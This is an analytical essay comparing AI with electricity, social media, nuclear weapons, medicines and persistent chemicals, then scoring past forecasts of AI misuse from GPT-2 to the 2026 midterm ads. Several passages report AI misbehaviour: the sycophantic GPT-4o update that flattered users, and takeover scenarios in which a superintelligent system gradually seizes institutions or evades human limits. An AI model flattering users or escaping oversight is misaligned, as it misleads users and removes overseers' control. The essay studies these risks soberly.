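Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. According to the economist Paul David, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for almost 40 years afterwards. Factory owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor until they had also rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers, which took years of trial and error.

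Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor retell this history in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) and expect AI to take a similar course. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt them, and finally organisations and laws change to make good use of them. Because each stage has its own speed limit, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the models improve very quickly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they do not mean minor.

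"AI as Normal Technology" draws some of its best evidence from fields where mistakes can do serious harm. It cites a review of about 50 ways in which organisations use predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on statistical methods that are decades old. A newer tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, helps explain this caution. It did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which could not help a doctor who had not yet noticed the infection.

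Lazar replies that AI can reach users much faster than earlier technologies could. The companies that build or finance the leading models also run software that every sector depends on, so they can reach billions of people with an over-the-air update. By 2010, Facebook could already deploy click-prediction research to 700 million users within months of its presentation at a conference. Lazar expects some fields to lag, but thinks others may get very powerful systems overnight.

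In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that making a technology available doesn't ensure that people use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. The two concede that instant access has changed how people adapt to a technology. People got used to the internet gradually, as prices fell and connections improved, but they now have to decide about each new use of AI as soon as they hear of it.

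Surveys from 2026 test both positions. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers employees, and the US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the Census figures for all businesses, and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) breaks them down by business size.

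| Group | Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employees, August 2026 | Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup |
| | Use it at least a few times a week | 32% | |
| | Use it daily | 16% | |
| US businesses, early October 2026 | Used AI in any business function | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US businesses with 250 or more employees, average of six surveys to early October 2026 | Used AI in any business function | 40.7% | Willison |
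| US employees whose organisation has introduced AI, May 2026 | Strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done there | 14% | Gallup |

Growth in businesses' use of AI is easy to misread because the Census Bureau changed its survey question. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) explains that the Bureau first asked whether businesses used AI to produce goods and services, and the share that did rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then asked about use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to have nearly doubled within weeks. Under the new wording alone, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in October 2026. Businesses had roughly expected this increase. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 20% to 23% of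 them said between December and May that they would be using AI within six months.

Technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of use (users divided by non-users) grow by a constant factor each year. In the Census figures, the odds for AI rose from 0.21 to 0.33 in under 11 months, a factor of about 1.66 a year. If that rate continued, half of US businesses would be using AI by around the end of 2028. Electricity spread more slowly. By David's figures, electric motors provided just under 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half, which implies a factor of only about 1.16 a year.

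AI therefore seems to be spreading much faster than electricity did, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. David's figures measure how much of the work electricity did, while a business counts as an AI user if it used AI even once in two weeks. Many businesses still make limited use of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of the businesses using AI did so in three or fewer functions, most commonly sales and marketing. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years.

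The measured level of adoption also depends on whether firms or individuals are surveyed. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in late 2025 about 18% of firms used AI, while about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. Some employees evidently use it even though their employer hasn't adopted it.

So far Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly work changes, and Lazar is right about how quickly people get access. Which pace matters depends on the harm. Electricity's benefits were long delayed because they required new factories, but many harms need no such reorganisation. Cover letters on Freelancer.com began to lose their value to employers within a month of the letter-writing tool's release. When only the model changes behind a product people already use habitually, deployment and diffusion happen together, which is how the sycophantic version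 of GPT-4o reached ChatGPT's users in two days.

A harm that depends on firms redesigning their work, such as a shortage of experienced staff after years without trainees, may well develop at a pace closer to that of electricity's adoption. The comparison can help forecast the pace of such changes, but it gives almost no indication of which harms to expect. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that it does. They regard unpredictable social effects as typical of powerful technologies, from cars to social media.

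### Social media

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in 2001, and the activist Eli Pariser in 2011, that the internet could surround people with opinions like their own. Software can select whatever a person already agrees with, so it seemed to follow that people would see little else. Lazar uses these "filter bubbles" as an example of predicting a technology's effects from its properties alone, and notes that the actual effects turned out to be much more complicated.

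Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested part of the theory on 23,377 Facebook users around the 2020 US election. About half of what a typical user saw came from like-minded sources, so the bubble was partly real. But when the researchers cut that material by about a third for three months, they found no measurable change in users' hostility towards the other party, the extremity of their views or their belief in false claims. The simple version of the forecast therefore looks wrong, although three months is short for people who had used Facebook for years, and an experiment on individuals cannot show how politicians and newspapers behave when everyone's feed changes.

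Researchers took even longer to get good evidence on mental health. From 2004, Facebook opened to one American college after another. This happened to be a staged release to whole communities, which is the kind best suited to revealing effects between people. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared student surveys from colleges that got Facebook earlier and later. It found that Facebook's arrival had worsened students' mental health, apparently because they compared themselves unfavourably with others. By the time the paper was published, Facebook had nearly three billion users. People still disagree about how far a result from the early site, which had no phone app, applies to teenagers today.

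Much of the data for that study had existed for over a decade, so the slowness of the harm only partly explains the delay. Researchers could have looked sooner, and they may also be able to look sooner at the effects of AI products that companies are now releasing to one country or customer group at a time.

Chatbot users mostly don't see posts by their peers, so the mechanism that Braghieri and colleagues propose for social media, comparison with peers, doesn't carry over to chatbots. Leaving a chatbot also doesn't mean losing contact with friends, as leaving a social network does. But companies adjust both kinds of product according to how users react to them, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings before the GPT-4o update. Someone who knew how social media companies had tuned their feeds for clicks had good reason to expect a chatbot tuned for approval to become more pleasing than useful.

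That fairly specific forecast came from one shared mechanism. The broader comparison gave vaguer guidance. In their follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor say that people used the comparison with social media to predict that chatbots would affect mental health, but that this is different from predicting which effects would emerge or how to avoid them.

### Nuclear technology

Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945. The following year the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. In 1968 the nuclear powers agreed on a treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. By then the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the weapons.

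*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has thousands of uses while a bomb has one, that companies are building AI whereas governments built the bomb, and that no AI disaster has persuaded everyone of the danger as Hiroshima did. Inspectors can also detect nuclear material, which is rare, hard to produce and radioactive. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which only a few companies can make, but chips give off no radiation. Anyone can also copy a trained model once it has been released, whereas uranium can't be copied.

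Hatz replies that the comparison can supply concepts and make ambitious ideas respectable even if the two technologies are not closely alike. For example, some researchers have adapted the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack if both were sure to be destroyed. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", countries deter one another from seeking dominance through AI because each can sabotage the others' projects. Similarly, a proposal to put AI under international control is harder to dismiss as naive if serious people once proposed the same for atomic energy.

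The last use Hatz describes is to warn. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, found that Soviet spies had got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until they are about to achieve very powerful AI, because even with security that strict, rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for it.

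Hatz is right that borrowing a concept or a bold proposal requires little similarity, because neither is a prediction. Ord's warning, however, predicts that secrets will leak. It can be sound even if AI is unlike a bomb in every other way, but only if AI companies leak secrets for similar reasons. One of the works Hatz reviews similarly infers from the Baruch Plan's failure that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. This inference depends on rivals today reasoning as the Soviet Union did.

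There has also been only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it to see whether luck decided the outcome. Hatz adds that as AI has advanced, researchers have moved from studying the scientists of the 1940s to studying later treaties and inspections, so the most relevant part of nuclear history may change faster than they can write about it.

Nuclear history offers little evidence about the systemic harms that arise when a whole society uses a technology, because the damage from a bomb does not depend on how many people own one for everyday purposes. It is more useful for forecasting how governments and companies will compete. One model that Hatz describes combines an arms race with a race to patent an invention. In this model, spending more on safety can sometimes increase the danger, because competitors who feel safer release less mature systems sooner.

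### Medicines

Drug companies in the United States must test a new medicine on patients before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will approve it. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them (32%) had a safety problem serious enough for an official warning or withdrawal. For half of those 71, the first such event came more than 4.2 years after approval. Only three were withdrawn for safety reasons, and most of the rest received a stronger warning on the label or a public safety notice.

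Trials miss these problems for much the same reasons that testing misses faults in AI. Some side effects are too rare to show up among a few thousand patients, and some trials are too short. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, when a longer trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The difference appeared only after 18 months of treatment. A doctor could hardly have noticed it, because heart attacks are also common among people who never take Vioxx.

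The 32% rate of safety events among drugs doesn't show that at least a third of AI systems will turn out to have serious faults after release, even though companies test them less strictly than drugs. The rate depends on how well the FDA collects reports of harm as well as how often drugs are harmful, and a country with no reporting system would record no safety events at all. A drug also stays chemically the same for decades, so evidence about it accumulates, whereas many AI models would be off the market within 4.2 years.

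A more transferable finding is that safety events were more common among drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline or through its accelerated pathway, which accepts less complete evidence of benefit. These drugs may also differ in other ways, such as treating more serious diseases. But it is reasonable to expect hurried reviews of AI systems to miss more too.

Even a perfect trial would compare patients one at a time, so it could not reveal a harm like antibiotic resistance. An antibiotic can be safe for everyone who takes it and still become useless, because widespread use favours resistant bacteria, which then infect people who never took the drug. British doctors began using methicillin around 1960, and researchers in Britain reported resistant bacteria in 1961. Resistance is probably a better model for systemic harm from AI than any side effect, because it arises from total use,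 even though each patient's decision to take the drug may be sensible. Researchers also understood resistance well enough to expect it. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of it in 1945, when the drug had only just gone on general sale.

### Persistent chemicals

Around 1961, DuPont toxicologists noticed that low doses of PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals, seemed to enlarge the livers of rats. They later found signs of a link with birth defects and prostate cancer. According to the essay on forever chemicals, DuPont suppressed the evidence. Public research took decades to catch up. Manufacturers put PFAS in raincoats and food packaging, and the chemicals eventually got into water supplies and people's blood.

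The harm from PFAS was hard to see because the chemicals break down extremely slowly, so small exposures add up. They also raise the risk of diseases that have other causes, so nobody can be sure that PFAS made a particular patient ill. And the people with the best data had a financial reason to keep it to themselves.

Parts of this carry over to AI. The essay's example is a hiring tool that consistently ranks certain candidates a little lower. This may damage a career as much as an outright rejection, but it is harder to observe and leaves no single decision to complain about. AI companies also hold most of the records of how people use their products. But a model leaves no residue in the body, so exposure ends when people stop using it. They may still not recover lost skills or missed promotions.

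The history of chemicals teaches us most about measurement. Regulators often have evidence about high doses and have to guess what low doses do. Suppose a study finds that 2% of programmers who use AI for 20 hours a week lose the ability to find errors by themselves, and suppose ten million others use it for two hours a week. The study would be compatible with at least two estimates of the harm to these light users. If the risk is proportional to use, 0.2% of them are affected, or 20,000 people, but if AI does no harm below five hours a week, none are.

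In the 1970s, American agencies produced very different estimates of risk from the same studies of asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances. In 1983 the National Academy of Sciences tried to resolve this by separating the scientific question of how large a risk is from the political question of what to do about it, but the disagreements continued. US regulators have assumed since the 1950s that the risk from radiation is proportional to the dose, however small the dose. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider that assumption, without citing new evidence.

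People who compare AI with PFAS or asbestos have chosen substances that turned out to be harmful. The sweetener saccharin also caused alarm, because very high doses gave rats bladder cancer, but scientists later concluded that the mechanism does not apply to people. In 2000 the US government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens.

A systemic harm also need not depend on a person's own exposure. PFAS in drinking water affect people who never bought products containing them, but each person's risk still depends on how much they swallow. A job applicant who never uses AI still loses the advantage of writing a good cover letter when other applicants use AI to write theirs.

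### The argument that AI has no precedent

Each of the five comparisons fails somewhere, and some people conclude that AI has no useful precedent at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is unusually general, spreads unusually fast and can act by itself.
2. No earlier technology combined these features.
3. Therefore the effects of earlier technologies are no guide to those of AI.

The premises are largely true, but the conclusion would follow only if these features changed every mechanism by which a technology affects society, and they clearly do not. For example, cover letters lost their value for a reason that Spence had described in 1973, and the software's ability to write other kinds of text made no difference.

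Generality is the least unusual of the three features, since electricity and computers also entered nearly every trade. No single comparison fits the whole of AI, because a hiring tool, a companion and a system that finds security flaws have little in common, but a forecaster can still compare each use with whatever resembles it. Generality also makes earlier automation a less reassuring precedent for jobs. When machines took over farm work, people could move to factories and offices, but a technology that changed every kind of work at once would leave workers fewer places to go.

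The adoption figures show that access to AI spreads very fast but changes to work do not. Fast harms also have precedents. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour, and automated trading is thought to have played a part. Regulators responded with new rules for halting trading automatically, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as evidence that society can regulate new dangers as they arise. But exchanges could halt trading quickly because all of it passed through a few places that somebody controlled, whereas a harm that spreads through millions of private conversations has no central point where it can be stopped.

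The claim that AI can act by itself is the hardest to assess by comparison with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they reject the idea of treating it like a separate species. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls this view "deeply wrong". Earlier machines have acted without supervision. The computer worm Stuxnet found and damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators false readings, but it followed a plan that people had written. Companies and armies can form plans their founders never intended, but they are made up of people, who can tire, change sides or be arrested. No earlier technology could both act without people, as the worm did, and form its own plans, as a company does, but an AI agent that makes its own plans can do both.

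*Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) accepts this and compares AI with the past one mechanism at a time. The essay, written with extensive help from AI, describes thirteen ways superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could cause a catastrophe and pairs each with historical cases. One precedent for a system gradually taking control of institutions that depend on it is the British East India Company, which began as a trading firm and ended up collecting taxes and commanding an army across much of India. The precedents for a small but better organised party seizing power include the Bolsheviks, who in 1917 quietly took over Petrograd's bridges, railway stations and telephone exchanges.

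This is a better method than asking whether AI as a whole is like electricity or nuclear weapons. It shows that a mechanism is possible, which answers anyone who dismisses it as science fiction. It does not show how often the mechanism leads to disaster, because the essay collects cases in which it did. To estimate a probability, a forecaster would also need cases in which it didn't. In March 1920, for example, right-wing officers occupied Berlin's government quarter, but their coup collapsed within days because workers went on strike and officials refused to obey them.

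*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) also tries to reason from past cases, by collecting reference classes, which are groups of cases that could supply a base rate. It grants that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. On some accounts, however, reference classes are the best place to start a forecast even when they feel unintuitive, and a forecaster who refuses to use any still needs another source for a first estimate.

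### History as reassurance and as warning

People who find history reassuring usually still expect AI to cause some harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect profound effects, including inequality and other harms like those of earlier technologies under capitalism. They argue that harm comes from the use of AI, which spreads slowly enough to give people many opportunities to intervene. They therefore prefer to make society more resilient, and they fear that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

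Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that none of seven earlier upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, was a singularity, meaning a break after which familiar laws and institutions no longer work. Societies eventually absorbed all seven through new norms and institutions. Makrehchi expects AI's typical effects to be governable too, but does not rule out a singularity in extreme cases.

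Seven cases are weak evidence about rare disasters. Even if each upheaval had carried a 35% chance of a break that no institution could absorb, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through all seven without one. Whether an upheaval was absorbed also depends on whose institutions one considers. Makrehchi lists the exchange of people, plants and diseases that followed Columbus's voyage of 1492, and describes its effects as massive but absorbed by states and markets. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses the Spanish conquests from the same period as a warning. The Aztec and Inca states ceased to exist instead of adapting through new norms, and the essay's comparison puts humanity in their position.

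People who see AI as unprecedented can also accept most of the evidence for slow diffusion. *AI is Not Normal Technology* agrees that effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. This reasoning is logically sound, because a gradual start does not rule out a sudden change later. Early adoption can show how quickly businesses take up today's AI, but it is much weaker evidence about systems that no longer need anyone to reorganise the work for them.

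Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. They also doubt that there is a sensible middle position, because the two views differ on what limits AI's effects. On one view, the limits are people's habits, laws and organisations, which a more capable model does not remove. On the other, a sufficiently capable system could get around those limits or do without the organisations, and the history of electricity would then stop being a useful guide when it is most needed.

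Makrehchi suggests three observations that could help to decide between the views: whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight, whether harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it, and whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. These are more informative than another argument over which technology AI resembles, but clear results on the last two might come only when the harm was well under way.

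Comparing one mechanism at a time can miss how mechanisms interact. A country could probably cope with a technology that changed every trade over forty years, or with one that changed a single trade in two years. Neither experience would show how it would cope with a technology that changed every trade in two years.

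## How forecasts of AI's social harms have turned out

Companies, researchers and journalists have been forecasting the harms of generative AI since at least 2019, so some of the forecasts are now old enough to check. Each can turn out in one of five ways:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Hit | The harm occurred as forecast |
| Miss | A harm occurred that the forecaster had not warned of |
| False alarm | The harm did not occur, and would not have occurred even if nobody had acted |
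| Self-defeating forecast | The harm did not occur because people acted on the forecast |
| Too vague to score | Nobody can say what would count as the forecast being wrong |

A false alarm is hard to distinguish afterwards from a warning that led people to prevent the harm, because the harm doesn't occur in either case. In the 1990s, engineers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and firms spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Sceptics point out that Italy spent far less and also had few problems. Others reply that such countries relied less on old software and benefited from other people's repairs. Settling the dispute would require finding an otherwise similar group that ignored the warning.

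Counting prevented harms as false alarms can badly distort a tally of warnings. Suppose that 60 of 100 warnings concern harms that would occur if nobody acted, and that people prevent half of those harms. Harm then follows only 30 of the warnings, and someone who scored the other 70 as false alarms would be wrong about 30 of them.

The choice of cases also distorts the tally. If 20 of 100 forecasts come true, and writers remember 16 of the 20 hits but only eight of the 80 failures, two-thirds of the forecasts they discuss will have come true. A writer who collects failed panics will make forecasts look less accurate than they were. The cases below are all well known, so the proportion of hits among them is very weak evidence of how often forecasts come true.

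Hindsight also distorts people's memory of forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked students how likely various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union were, and later asked them to recall their answers. For events they believed had happened, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had. Readers can similarly give a vague warning too much credit after the fact. It helps to check the original wording and to score separately what it predicted about the kind of harm, its size, its timing and the technology's main users.

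### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs, and declined to release the full model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). The list gives no probabilities or dates and leaves room for other uses that nobody could yet anticipate, so it would be almost impossible to prove wrong. But by withholding the full model, OpenAI implied a more definite claim, that GPT-2 was risky enough to justify breaking with the field's habit of sharing.

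Many academic language researchers disagreed. Howard (2019) reported the next day, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, that some of them said the model was nothing special and the secrecy was a bid for publicity.

OpenAI at first published only a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). It then released versions with 355 million in May 2019, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It also recommends that a neutral board decide who gets early access, since auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish something unflattering.

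Over the nine months, researchers gathered much evidence about what the model could do. In August, OpenAI reported a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the better samples, as a propagandist would. By November, OpenAI also knew that the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the previous one 6.72, so releasing the full model would add little. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadism and anarchism.

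None of that is evidence that anyone was misusing the model. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model probably did little to prevent harm. More than five groups had built their own copies by August 2019, and anybody could download the full model from that November. If OpenAI's secrecy had been the main obstacle, misuse should have surged in 2020, but nobody seems to have documented a surge. Better defences are not a convincing explanation either, because OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, which the company considered too unreliable for use by itself. Some misuse surely went unnoticed, but the warning about GPT-2 itself is best described as a false alarm.

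The same list was much more accurate for later models. OpenAI had also correctly predicted in November 2019 that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent. In 2022, a programmer adapted another language model to imitate the politics board of the forum 4chan and let it post there thousands of times. Vee's *Automated Trolling* (2022) emphasises that such a system can produce hateful language at scale. After ChatGPT appeared, Vice's *AI Spam Is Already Flooding the Internet* reported Amazon reviews and tweets containing the phrase "as an AI language model", which ChatGPT often used when refusing a request. Searching for the phrase finds only spam whose senders didn't delete it, so it is a poor guide to the total. OpenAI had listed these uses about three or four years before they appeared, but had expected them from the wrong model.

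### The dispute over OpenAI's caution

In March 2025, OpenAI gave a different account of its caution over GPT-2. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap, so it thought it could only practise for this by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI now expects continuous progress and prefers to learn from releasing its systems.

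Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that "none" of this depended on expecting a sudden leap (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He feared that OpenAI's new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who raised a concern, so that companies would keep releasing models until someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

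The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage about the motive. They discuss the falling cost of fake content and do not mention a leap. They do call the decision an experiment and express hope that it would help the field develop rules for publishing research, so the decision was partly a rehearsal for later models. But a developer can want a rehearsal even if it expects gradual progress.

Brundage's version also makes OpenAI's method sound a little more planned than it seems to have been. In February 2019, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review describes the staged release as a revision of that stance, made in May.

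A nine-month delay can be sensible even if the feared misuse is unlikely, so whether the forecast came true doesn't settle whether OpenAI was too cautious with GPT-2. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries that people will conclude that OpenAI looked silly without understanding why the decision was a mistake, and will then respond too late when it matters. His worry seems right, because even if the critics were right about GPT-2, it was one weak model, and developers still have to make decisions about much stronger ones, as Anthropic did when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

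### GPT-3

OpenAI began giving developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. The model ran on OpenAI's own servers, so the company could monitor how developers used it. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that the company had designed its rules and detection mainly around the risks that it and outside researchers had predicted, such as misleading political content. OpenAI went on to stop hundreds of people who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

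OpenAI had not thought of some of these uses, and had anticipated others without expecting them to be so common. Spam was presumably one of the uses it had underestimated, since it was on the February 2019 list. Misjudging which uses would be common affected OpenAI's defences. It limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that the limits had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be more dangerous.

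These findings cover only the misuse that OpenAI caught, and state propagandists probably hide better than people selling pills. But OpenAI had built its detection to look for political deception, so it should have been especially likely to find it. In May 2024, the company reported five covert influence operations that had used its models, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. None had gained a large audience by using them. The political deception that had been forecast did occur, but it came later than expected and was far from the most common misuse.

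### Elections in 2024

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, based on a survey of nearly 1,500 experts. The report warned that deception might undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments and lead to unrest, as billions of people were about to vote and AI was making false content easier to produce.

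Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had already made the opposite forecast in *Misinformation reloaded?* (October 2023). They argued that there was already more misinformation than people wanted to consume, so a larger supply would make little difference. They also doubted that better quality or personal targeting would change much, because cruder fakes already satisfied people looking for misinformation.

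Later studies support the sceptics. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security found 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the French and European elections combined, but no sign that they had changed a result. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from around the world and judged that half were not meant to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated.

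In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election, and the judges mentioned the opaque use of AI. But the evidence that officials published was mainly about coordinated accounts and paid promotion on TikTok, neither of which requires deepfakes. The Forum's warning about disinformation in general was therefore more accurate than the popular version about AI.

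People had also acted on the warnings. US regulators banned AI-generated voices in unsolicited robocalls after one imitated President Biden, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of candidates in the month before the US election. These measures may have prevented some fakes, but other image generators readily produced images of the same candidates, so the measures can hardly explain most of the gap between forecast and outcome. The fear that AI deepfakes would decide elections in 2024 was largely mistaken.

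### The 2026 midterms

AI-made political ads appeared in 2026 in the quantity that many people had expected in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, published its first count of these ads in May 2026 in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and updated it in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Rogelberg (2026) gives the project's October figures in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Deck (2026) reports a later total from Poynter, a journalism institute, in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

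| Reported in | AI-made ads found | Spending on them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May 2026 | 33 | At least $19.7 million | Wesleyan Media Project |
| Early September 2026 | At least 164 | Just under $80 million | Wesleyan Media Project |
| October 2026 (ads to 11 October) | 220 | More than $137 million | Rogelberg |
| November 2026 | Not given | $187 million | Deck |

Deck puts the final figure at more than 3,000 times the spending in 2024. The ratio is so high mainly because the Wesleyan group found less than $50,000 in spending for 2024. If the group had missed a single $200,000 ad, the ratio would fall to about 750, which would still be an enormous increase.

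More than 70% of the 220 ads did not disclose that AI had helped make them. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws for the missing disclosures. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers find some AI ads by searching for disclosures. The uses of AI ranged from replacing stock footage of a handshake to inventing a speech. In the Texas Senate race, an ad for the Republican Ken Paxton showed the Democrat James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue he had never given.

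AI-generated political ads do not seem to have had the feared effect on the election results. Javaid (2026) reported after the election that the ads had not swayed voters (*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won. Republicans, who were behind 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending according to Rogelberg, suffered heavy losses.

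Election results are weak evidence about advertising, though. Without the AI ads, Republicans might have lost by more. They might also have lost by less, if FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* is right that growing evidence points to a backlash. Finding out which would take an experiment that showed the ads in some places and not in others, as researchers have long done with ordinary political advertising.

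The systemic version of the forecast is about belief in general. In February, the Texas Tribune (2026) quoted Ernesto Calvo, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, predicting that AI images would "in the long term" make voters care less about factual accuracy. Some months later, experts told PolitiFact they worried about the public struggling to make sense of what was real. Travis Ridout, a director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to stop believing anything.

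The poll in Rafferty (2026), *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*, does not clearly confirm Calvo's forecast, because it counts only people who have since found out that an ad fooled them. People who are still fooled would answer no. Testing the forecast will require asking the same survey questions over many years, and even that may not settle it, because Calvo gave no date or size.

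Forecasters also largely misjudged who would be responsible. Much of the concern in 2024 was about foreign governments and anonymous forgers, but in 2026 campaigns and their allied committees were paying for the ads, often under their own names.

### Discriminatory algorithms

Barocas and Selbst warned in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that algorithms which learn from past decisions can inherit the prejudices of the decision-makers. Lazar, who defends careful forecasting of AI's effects, thinks the harm has been less severe than such research gave readers reason to fear. He credits the researchers, who showed in advance that careless systems would be biased, proposed remedies and argued against using systems that nobody could repair. If he is right, their forecasts were self-defeating, and succeeded by helping to reduce the harm they predicted.

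The best evidence for this claim comes from face-analysis software. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Megvii could guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst product misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, all three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The second test also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. Their products misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

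Amazon and Kairos serve as the comparison group because they ignored the warning, or at least did not think it applied to them. The comparison strongly suggests that publicity made the named companies fix their products. But it covers only five companies, and it measures errors on test photographs rather than harm to people. The first study also examined products already on sale, so the companies were responding to a measurement, not a forecast.

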